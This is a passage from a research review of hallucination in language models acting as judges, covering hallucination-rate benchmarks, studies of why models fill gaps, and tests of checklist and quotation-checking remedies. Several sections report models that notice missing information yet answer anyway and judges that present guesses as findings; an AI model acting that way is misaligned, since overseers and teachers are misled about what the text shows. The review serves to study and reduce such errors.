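The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which can be used to calculate the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Since it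 failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. The table gives similar estimates for three other models, calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
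| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was between about 65% and 79%. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it gave wrong answers to between 12% and 21% of all questions.

A low rate shows that a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer, so a model that knows little can still have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

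These figures are weak evidence about how often the same models would invent a step in a pupil's work. Every question in the test has an answer that some expert knows, so the model has to recognise when it doesn't know the answer. A model judging whether a pupil multiplied before she subtracted has to recognise when the page doesn't show the order, in which case an expert couldn't tell from the page either. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

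### Staying within a document

Liu and colleagues use an invented news story to show how to check a summary. In the story, TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and its chief executive blames supply problems. A model's summary gets the revenue right but falsely claims that the company beat expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance.

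If two of the three claims in a summary are false, a researcher could report an error rate of 67%, counting claims, or 100%, counting summaries. The choice matters even more for long texts. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, about 10% of summaries with five claims would contain an error, compared with 45% of summaries with 30 claims. An error rate for summaries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted and how long the summaries typically were.

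When a model answers from retrieved documents, the system first searches for documents that seem relevant, and the model writes an answer based on them. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user describes Freedonia as a place on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people.

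The document contradicts the claims about the capital, but it neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the population. A count of false claims would leave out the population claim, although the model seems to have made it up just as freely. The count would also leave out many of the unsupported claims in MirageBench, such as the leadership skills in a letter of recommendation, which the three known facts don't contradict.

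The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. This is a rate per case, so a long answer with one misleading sentence could count the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. The figure also combines different causes, since an assistant can misread the right article or accurately report the wrong one. A judge, by contrast, usually receives the text it needs, although the blank steps in Xia and colleagues' experiment show that software can fail to deliver it.

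### Counting hops in multi-step questions

Some questions need facts from several documents. To name Dambar Shah's grandchild, for example, a model might need one document stating that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah and another stating that Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) calls each use of a new document a hop, and compares the model's hops with the ones the question requires.

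They labelled two other features of each answer, coverage and overthinking. Coverage is whether the model found all the necessary documents. They use "overthinking" to mean giving details that don't help answer the question, or reasoning in circles, such as checking the same relation more than twice. Human annotators labelled 1,080 answers to questions from three existing collections. The answers came from six models dating from early 2025 or earlier. The table shows the percentage of answers with overthinking.

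| Question collection | Lowest of the six models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Highest of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 19.1% | 22.1% | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| HotpotQA | 12.0% | 22.7% | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| MuSiQue (the hardest) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

These overthinking rates don't measure hallucination, because an unnecessary detail can be true. Yadav and colleagues claim that overthinking in the two easier collections almost always led to a wrong answer. That is hard to reconcile with their results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where at least 19% of every model's answers involved overthinking but accuracy was near perfect. They may have meant that most wrong answers involved overthinking, which is a much weaker claim.

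The hop counts are more useful for comparison with judging. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 had high answer accuracy, but a much smaller share of its reasoning had exactly the right hops. Scoring only the answers would have missed this, much as many judges missed the planted flaws in VAIR when the final answer was correct.

Yadav and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini classify the reasoning, giving it the question, the documents and the annotators' guidelines. Having the sources didn't make it a reliable judge of difficult reasoning. Its agreement with people ranged from 73.5 to 92.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only from 46.6 to 78.3% on MuSiQue, depending on which model had written the answers.

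### A true conclusion can still be an error

Hallucinated evidence is often easier to check than a false answer to a factual question. To catch the false answer that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, someone has to look up the winner, who was Jon Fosse. But when a model judging a pupil's work cites a line she didn't write, such as "42 − 6 = 36", a reader only needs to check her page.

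Over-inference is harder to check, because a judge's claim can be true even when the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose a teacher talks to the pupil and finds that she can take 15% off the price of a coat. The judge was right that she understands discounts in general, but "14 pens, so 36" still didn't support that claim, since the judge would have written the same comment about a pupil who had copied the answer.

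Tests of factual recall don't count lucky guesses as errors. AA-Omniscience, for example, marks a guess that happens to be right as correct and excludes it from the hallucination rate. A test of judging should count a judge's lucky guess as an over-inference unless the judge hedged it.

In research on hallucination, a true statement can still count as an error. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the document, so the paper classifies it as an intrinsic hallucination. A judge makes a similar mistake if it silently corrects a pupil's slip and reports the corrected line as what the pupil wrote.

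A claim can also be wrong without being a hallucination. Bang and colleagues describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. This was wrong by late 2024, but they don't call it a hallucination because the training data supported it. Similarly, a judge can make a reasonable, hedged inference from a page and still be wrong about the writer.

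### A correct verdict can hide the error

When a model answers a factual question, researchers check the answer itself. A judge gives both a verdict and an explanation, and the hallucinated evidence is usually in the explanation. For example, Mittal and Arike's judges often reported an error in an altered solution but blamed the wrong step. A score based on verdicts alone would have counted these responses as correct.

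Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in another of its tests, which covers legal work. It says graders check each document a model produces against the source files, and a document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Researchers could score judges the same way by requiring them to explain their verdicts and counting a correct verdict only if every line the judge cites is in the text.

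### A missing step leaves nothing to look up

Fact-checking methods usually divide an output into separate claims and check each one. The definition from Liu and colleagues works this way, so it covers only what the output asserts. The TechCorp summary left out the 8% fall in share price that the article reported, but this omission doesn't count as a false claim. Likewise, if a judge gives "14 pens, so 36" full marks for completeness without comment, there is no sentence to check, only a mark that implies nothing is missing.

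Omissions can get worse without affecting a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A measure that counts only false statements would not show this decline, and a model could improve its score on such a measure by writing less.

To count omissions, researchers need to know in advance what a complete answer contains. This is easier with multi-step questions, because the people who write them specify which documents a solver needs. But the measure then counts shortcuts as omissions. Yadav and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes skipped intermediate hops and still answered correctly. Whether that is a fault depends on the instructions, as it does when a pupil leaves out a multiplication step.

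### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The following rates look similar, but each has a different denominator.

| Rate | What it is a share of | What happened in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Factual questions that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly | It gave a wrong answer |
| 55% | Sound mathematics solutions | GPT-4.1 reported an error |
| 53% | DeepSeek-R1's answers to MuSiQue questions | The reasoning included overthinking |
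| 45% | News cases in the broadcasters' test | An assistant misrepresented the news |
| 42% | Claims about the invented people in MirageBench | The three known facts didn't support the claim |

Even with the same denominator, these rates wouldn't be comparable, because the tests also differ in difficulty and instructions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that the best models found hard. Artificial Analysis later removed the ones that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models hadn't changed. In MirageBench, models had to write dating profiles and letters of recommendation, which almost forced them to invent something. AA-Omniscience encourages models to abstain, while many judging prompts require a verdict.

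A fair comparison would give the same model the same texts at the same effort setting, and change only the task. For example, researchers could take a set of worked solutions, delete a step from half of them, and ask the model to summarise each solution, answer questions about it and judge whether every step is there. All three prompts should allow the model to reply that the text doesn't show something. They could then check every claim in the outputs against the solution under one set of rules, and report errors per claim and per output. They should count missed gaps separately, since these may leave no claim to check. Factual recall doesn't fully fit this comparison, because it involves no source text.

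Liu and colleagues recommend artificial settings in which researchers specify everything that is true, so that the labels don't depend on annotators' opinions. For judging, a program could generate a pupil's working, record how the imaginary pupil reached the answer, and then remove some lines. The researchers would know both what was on the page and what had happened, so they could distinguish an over-inference that happened to be true from one that was false. The lines to remove would need to be chosen carefully, because real pupils tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them, and a program that deletes lines at random would leave out different ones.

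## Why do models fill gaps instead of saying the text does not show it?

The best-supported cause is training that rewards right answers and gives no reward for admitting that information is missing. When researchers changed those rewards, models either abstained less or started abstaining again. Familiar associations and long deliberation probably also contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker. Almost all of these experiments had models answer questions rather than judge someone's reasoning, so applying the results to judges requires assuming that the same causes operate there.

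### When guessing is the best strategy

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine score answers this way, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Language models mark the answers in four of the ten, so a confident wrong answer may sometimes be marked right.

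As an alternative, they suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Abstaining scores zero, so the best strategy is to answer when p is above t and abstain when it is below.

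Suppose a judge has to say whether the pupil who wrote "14 pens, so 36" multiplied before she subtracted, and the examiners know the answer because they watched her. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake.)

| Judge's confidence | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
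|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Answer |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the judge should answer even when it can only guess. With the penalty, it should abstain even at 70% confidence, when its answer is probably right.

If the judge is instead asked what the page shows, "the page doesn't show the order" is the right answer and should get full credit. But many tests of judges contain no such questions. Mittal and Arike's error test and Yeadon and colleagues' physics test both labelled every solution as sound or flawed, so a judge had nothing to gain by abstaining. Xia and colleagues allowed "cannot decide" but counted it as no flag.

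Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce falsehoods. A model trained to imitate text can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. A pupil's unwritten working is even harder to get right, since it appears nowhere in the data.

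These results concern idealised models and test-takers. They show that guessing raises expected scores under common scoring rules, but only a training experiment could show that real models guess for this reason.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A right answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions much less often, and in some cases the refusal rate fell by more than 80%.

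The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often the models refused new unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Mathematics, answerable training only | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual, answerable training only | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
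| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

In one of the unanswerable problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem says the numbers start at 1, but the altered version doesn't. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was erased. That fits if the numbers are 27 to 44, but they could also be 1 to 69, in which case the erased number is 7. A model trained with some unanswerable problems replied that it didn't know.

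This is causal evidence, because the two kinds of training differed in only a tenth of the problems. Accuracy fell by five points or less on four of the five sets of answerable problems, so the models weren't simply refusing everything. They also improved on factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", which suggests that they learned something more general than how to spot altered mathematics problems. But the method didn't work well for the smallest model, and about 13% of the altered problems checked by hand were not properly unanswerable.

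Comparisons between existing models give similar results. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, many of them unanswerable. Models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. This evidence is correlational, because two released models can differ in more than their reasoning training.

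Sun and colleagues apply a similar idea to judging. They suggest that training on final answers teaches a model to produce answers, so when it judges a solution, it solves the problem itself and checks whether the answers match. This would explain why their judges accepted solutions with bad reasoning but the right answer, but Sun and colleagues did not test the explanation. Shi and colleagues didn't either, since their models never judged a solution.

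Sun and colleagues also found that models trained to score individual steps missed many of the flaws, so training on final answers can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for correct verdicts on reasoning, and then have both judge the flawed solutions from VAIR.

### Familiar associations

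A model may also fill a gap with whatever usually goes there. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many hallucinations happen when a familiar association outweighs what the prompt supports. One example is a question about a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the choices. A model might still choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

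One study used 2,925 questions in which a description fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that settled which was correct. When the models saw only the description and the two names, error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2, both at their lower reasoning settings. When the prompt also included profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight model settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%.

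Lack of knowledge explains only some of these errors. The researchers also asked the models about the decisive facts in two separate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its low setting, answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs.

It's less clear that familiar associations explain the rest. If models just favoured famous names, they should make more mistakes when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but they made fewer in all eight settings. Hu and colleagues conclude that the preference comes from more specific links, such as between a person and an award, but they couldn't measure how common those links were in the training data. Their mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter, because its main version assumes that the prompt doesn't change which of the two candidates the model favours, which is close to assuming the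 conclusion. They describe their evidence as behavioural and don't claim to have found the cause of each error.

This association could explain over-inference from a keyword. It is a plausible cause in Zhai's example of the student who mentions temperature, because rising temperature and faster particles often appear together in science lessons. It may also explain why the models assumed that a course with an exam had a written one.

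But a judge's prompt includes the student's answer, and the scientist errors nearly disappeared when the relevant facts were in the prompt. A second set of questions is closer to the judge's task, and included everyday choices such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, even though the prompt contained everything needed to see that the car has to be there. Across 500 everyday questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

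A keyword in a short answer may be even more misleading than these prompts, because nothing else in the answer contradicts the association. To test this conjecture, researchers could give a judge three versions of a student's answer: one with only the keyword, one that expresses the same idea in unusual words, and one that combines the keyword with a clear misconception, such as particles swelling when heated. If the judge relies on associations, it should give more credit for the keyword alone than for the unusual wording, and sometimes overlook the misconception.

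### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Overthinking is long deliberation that adds no evidence and may lead away from a correct first reading. When Fan, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, the model wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2 (*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, 2025).

They also removed a necessary number from each of 582 school word problems. The table compares the average length, in tokens, of responses to the complete and incomplete problems. The first four models are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, and the last two are not.

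| Model | Complete problem | Number missing | Abstained when the number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1,896 | 4,780 | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the other two models wrote slightly less. Most of the reasoning models also abstained less often, but o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table, so reasoning training doesn't always reduce abstention. Problem difficulty also mattered. When competition problems were missing a premise, GPT-4o abstained only 15.4% of the time and Gemini 1.5 only 5.8%.

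The reasoning models often flagged the problem early. In 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete word problems, DeepSeek-R1 questioned whether the problem was solvable, on average by the second step, but it usually went on to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often fail to abstain when it isn't.

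In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model notices missing information separately from how often it abstains. Training a Qwen3 reasoning model on questions with missing premises raised its abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the trained model recognised that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, so in at least 14% of all cases it noticed the gap and answered anyway.

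DeepSeek-R1 did much the same as a judge when it noticed the missing subtraction in the problem about Henry's bicycle ride and excused it.

Long deliberation may cause the failure to abstain, or both may come from the same training. Fan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning puts too little limit on length, but they didn't test this. They did train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas. Its abstention rate on incomplete word problems fell from 34.0% to 5.2%, and its average response grew from 262 to 2,447 tokens. This is causal evidence that a model can pick up both behaviours by imitation, but it doesn't show whether one causes the other.

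A later experiment comes closer to separating them. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four small reasoning models with several rewards. One reward depended only on whether the model answered or abstained correctly, not on length. It improved abstention, but the models' average reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. Models can therefore learn to abstain more without thinking much less, which suggests that length is partly a symptom.

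### Reasoning past a correct answer

Long reasoning can also go wrong when the question has an answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut reasoning traces off after each step and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3 gave the right answer when stopped partway through but a wrong one at the end on 22.1% of questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on 33.3% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

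Some of the early correct answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, because a model that changes its answer often enough will eventually reach the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, the problem was more common on open-ended questions than multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what we would expect from guessing. This is a reasonable argument against guessing as the main explanation, although the two kinds of question may differ in other ways.

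Another model classified 4,842 of the failures in those tests, attributing most to faulty logic or misreading the image and few to arithmetic. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then reported only two missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. The extra reasoning produced a false observation, much as a model judging a sound solution might reread it and report a fault that isn't there.

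Reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to work with bad information. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, gave two small models 6,828 science questions, with and without extra background information. The models could answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was as follows:

| Information in the prompt | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
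|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| One misleading statement | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Two misleading statements | 74.9% | 77.0% |

Zhao and colleagues call reasoning a double-edged sword because misleading statements reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first. One model still did better with reasoning in every row of the results, but the other, Hunyuan-7B, did slightly worse with reasoning when it saw two misleading statements (62.5% compared with 63.6%).

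The study also looked at questions that a model, given no extra information in the prompt, answered correctly only when it didn't reason. These made up 1.05% of the total for Qwen3 and 7.50% for Hunyuan. The main causes included over-analysis, where the model focused on a minor detail and missed the main point, and applying a correct rule where it didn't belong. But reasoning corrected far more answers than it spoiled, fixing 10.91% of questions for Qwen3 and 20.45% for Hunyuan.

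More reasoning also helped some models in the test with pairs of scientists. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 23.90% to 6.22% at its high reasoning setting. Overthinking causes some errors, but that does not mean judges should think as little as possible.

A judge that writes more isn't necessarily more careful. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote more when judging flawed solutions with correct answers than when solving the problems themselves. Overthinking could explain this, but a judge may also write more because the solution is confusing.

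### Do newer models still behave this way?

Many models tested in 2026 still fill gaps instead of abstaining. Gu and colleagues tested a set of models, some of them closed, that did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of those with missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that every one was worse at abstaining than at answering. They had warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed this. The models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going.

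These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Those models seem to vary a great deal in how often they fill gaps, judging by Artificial Analysis' hallucination rates and Claude Opus 5's abstentions on blank steps. Language models evidently don't have to fill gaps.

Abstention rates also depend on the reason a question is unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, lists six:

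- The prompt leaves out a necessary premise.
- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false premise.
- The answer is a matter of opinion.
- The question has several possible meanings.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.

Judging incomplete reasoning is most like the first case. A model that readily answers that nobody knows whether aliens exist may still invent a missing step in the reasoning, so a single average over all six cases could be misleading.

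Counting every response as either an answer or an abstention also hides useful differences. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses five categories for responses to problems with missing premises. The table applies them to the question of whether the pupil multiplied before she subtracted.

| Category | What a judge might reply |
|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | Yes, she multiplied first. |
| Explicit assumption | Assuming she used the usual method, she multiplied first. |
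| Abstention | The page doesn't show the order. |
| Conditional answer | If she worked out 14 × 3, then yes. If she took off two pens first, then no. |
| Request for the premise | Please ask her to write out her working. |

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* ranks the last two above a general refusal because they show what information would settle the question. For a judge, the first reply is the worst because it presents a guess as a finding. The second is much better because a teacher can see the assumption and reject it.

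### Do people do the same?

People fill gaps too, so it may seem unfair to call this a fault in models. Students bluff in exams for the reason Kalai and colleagues describe, and readers routinely supply what a writer leaves out.

Still, people seem better than models at recognising that a question can't be answered. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 126 people to judge whether questions were answerable, with six questions each. The participants were more accurate on answerable questions but probably did better than chance on unanswerable ones, and every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than they were. People spent about the same time on both kinds of question, whereas the models tended to write more when there was no answer.

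The comparison favours people in some ways. They first saw an example of each kind of question and chose between two buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a response. The researchers also excluded 43 participants who failed an attention check. A fairer test would give the models the same examples and two options.

People did much worse at a task closer to judging. Sun and colleagues' participants were near chance at noticing missing steps. One likely reason is that a reader who can work out a missing step may fill it in without noticing the gap, whereas nobody can solve a problem that is missing a number it needs. A judge that passes "14 pens, so 36" as complete may therefore do no worse than many people.

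When people did answer unanswerable questions, they often relied on their own circumstances. For example, someone asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name the leader of their own country. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as the usual number of students on a campus, and calculate with it. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at only a limited number of responses, so this difference needs more study. If it is real, human markers may fill gaps as often as models do in some tasks, but with different information. A teacher might assume that a pupil used the method taught in class, while a model might fill in the most common method in its training data.

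## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

The best-tested way to help a judge detect omissions is to list what the text should contain and have the judge check each item separately. In a study of clinical notes, this worked better than rewording the prompt or letting the judge reason for longer, although the judge still missed most omissions. Exact quotations, abstention and human review help with other errors, but they can add false alarms or work for people. None of these remedies helps if the judge never received the whole text, so that is worth checking first.

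### A test with one missing fact

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, tested judges that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. The researchers needed pairs of notes that were identical except for one missing fact. Public collections of simulated consultations include clinicians' notes, but all 98 of the notes that the researchers audited disagreed with their transcripts in some important way. They therefore built their own pairs:

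1. A model read only the transcript and listed the facts that a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each.
2. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing ones, and for information from outside the transcript.
3. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, and kept the result as the complete version.
4. They located every mention of a chosen fact and had a model remove it. In some pairs they deliberately left a trace, such as a second mention under another heading.
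5. Two models from different companies checked that the removal had worked and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact completely was difficult, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the last check. The main test had 293 pairs of notes with an omission and 202 in which one note contained an added or altered fact.

The main measure was how often a judge scored the faulty note below its complete version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. This measures whether a judge can tell the two notes apart, not how often it would usefully flag a faulty note in real use, where nobody has the complete version.

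### Why a single prompt did badly

The basic judge was GPT-5.4 without reasoning. It read the transcript and the note, then gave one score from 0 to 10 for faithfulness and completeness. On 131 omission pairs set aside for testing, it reached only 0.570. On the full set, it gave both notes the same score in 63% of omission pairs and scored the incomplete one lower in 27%. It reached 0.895 when a fact was added or altered. This fits the researchers' explanation that an omission leaves the judge nothing to cite.

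Asking the judge eight times and averaging the scores helped a little. Using software to rewrite the prompt automatically produced no reliable gain. The table shows the results on the 131 test pairs when the researchers let the judge reason at greater length, gave it a list of facts from the transcript, or did both.

| Judge | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reasoning | 0.570 |
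| One overall score, large reasoning budget | 0.670 |
| One overall score with a list of facts, no reasoning | 0.634 |
| One overall score with a list of facts, large reasoning budget | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 |

The list alone closed about 30% of the gap between 0.570 and 0.786. The rest seems to come from making the judge commit to an answer about every fact. Extra reasoning helped the basic prompt but barely helped a carefully written prompt about omissions, which went from 0.635 to 0.649. Both rows with a list come from single runs, so their values are less certain than the others.

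### How to build the pipeline

The version that scored 0.786 works as follows:

1. Give a model the transcript without the note, and ask for a numbered list of clinically important facts. Each entry should contain one fact and the evidence for it. The researchers used Claude Opus 5, which listed about 39 facts per consultation.
2. Before sending that prompt, have a program search it for passages from the note, and stop if it finds any. Otherwise the note could influence the list.
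3. Give a model from another company the note and the numbered facts, and ask whether each fact is present or absent. Paraphrases, abbreviations and facts in unexpected sections count as present. The researchers used GPT-5.4 without reasoning.
4. Ask again about any number the model skipped. If it still gives no answer, treat the whole result as a failure.
5. Divide the number of facts present by the total.

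A longer version scored slightly lower, at 0.762, but its alarms are more useful. After the first step, GPT-5.5 removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. Without seeing these grades, the checking model marks each fact as "full", "partial" or "absent". GPT-5.5 then rechecks the absent facts, and can overturn a verdict only by quoting words that a program finds in the note. This recheck overturned 79 of 299 absences but did not improve the overall results, so a rebuilt pipeline could probably omit it.

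Finally, the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. With false alarms held at 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6%. The cut-off did worse because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and incomplete ones 92.9%.

### What the pipeline still misses

On the full set, the rule flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to list the facts itself before checking them flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones when run with a large reasoning budget. It cost about $0.05 a note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline. However, it flagged a note by giving it a score below 10, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact and how serious it is.

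Both methods did poorly when the note mentioned the fact again elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the long prompt flagged four. It is debatable whether these are omissions, but the second mention was usually under a different heading, where a hurried doctor might not look. The longer pipeline was also poor at spotting added or altered facts, scoring 0.661, so it would need to run alongside an ordinary judge.

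The false-alarm rates did not carry over to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit found nothing wrong, and the long prompt flagged 44.2%. Some of these alarms may point to real omissions that the audit missed, but anyone using either method would have to recalibrate the threshold on their own notes.

The pipeline may also have benefited from its resemblance to the procedure that created the test, and the researchers sell evaluation tools. They point out that a crude fact-by-fact checker with different prompts scored 0.801 on the same test pairs. This is good evidence that checking facts separately helps, though a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

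### Listing the steps before reading a solution

A judge of a pupil's work has no transcript of the pupil's thinking, so the list would have to come from the question, the marking scheme or a model solution. For the pens problem, the list might include a multiplication, a subtraction and an answer. A judge that has to check "14 pens, so 36" for all three could hardly overlook the missing steps. This is a sensible extension of the clinical method, but none of these experiments tested it on worked solutions. The nearest evidence is that experts' analytic rubrics improved the marks given by Mixtral, a much weaker model.

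The main risk is that the list will include too much. The crude fact checker used about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no real note would include, and under its own rule it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Extending the pipeline's rule from critical facts to supporting ones raised detection to 59.0%, but also raised false alarms to 35.7%. o3-mini made a similar mistake when it penalised students for skipping optional steps. Whoever writes the list should mark each step as required or optional before seeing any solutions, and allow for other methods. For example, a pupil who subtracts two pens and works out 12 × 3 should not fail for leaving out 14 × 3.

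### Quotations that a program can check

Hallucinated evidence is easy to catch if the judge must quote the text for every claim, because a program can search for the quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models could quote medical guidelines when answering 222 questions about them. The models had to follow each claim with a short quotation and the section it came from. A program searched that section for the quotation, ignoring differences in capitals and minor symbols and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. A judge then decided whether the quotation supported everything in the claim.

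| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims with full support from the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 often quoted too little to fully support its claims, so its low score doesn't mean that it made up most of them. Nearly all of its quotations gave partial support, and when Zhang and colleagues searched the same material for better ones, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

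A string match would reject "42 − 6 = 36" as a quotation because the pupil never wrote it, but it wouldn't prevent over-inference. It would still accept "14 pens, so 36" as evidence that she understands discounts.

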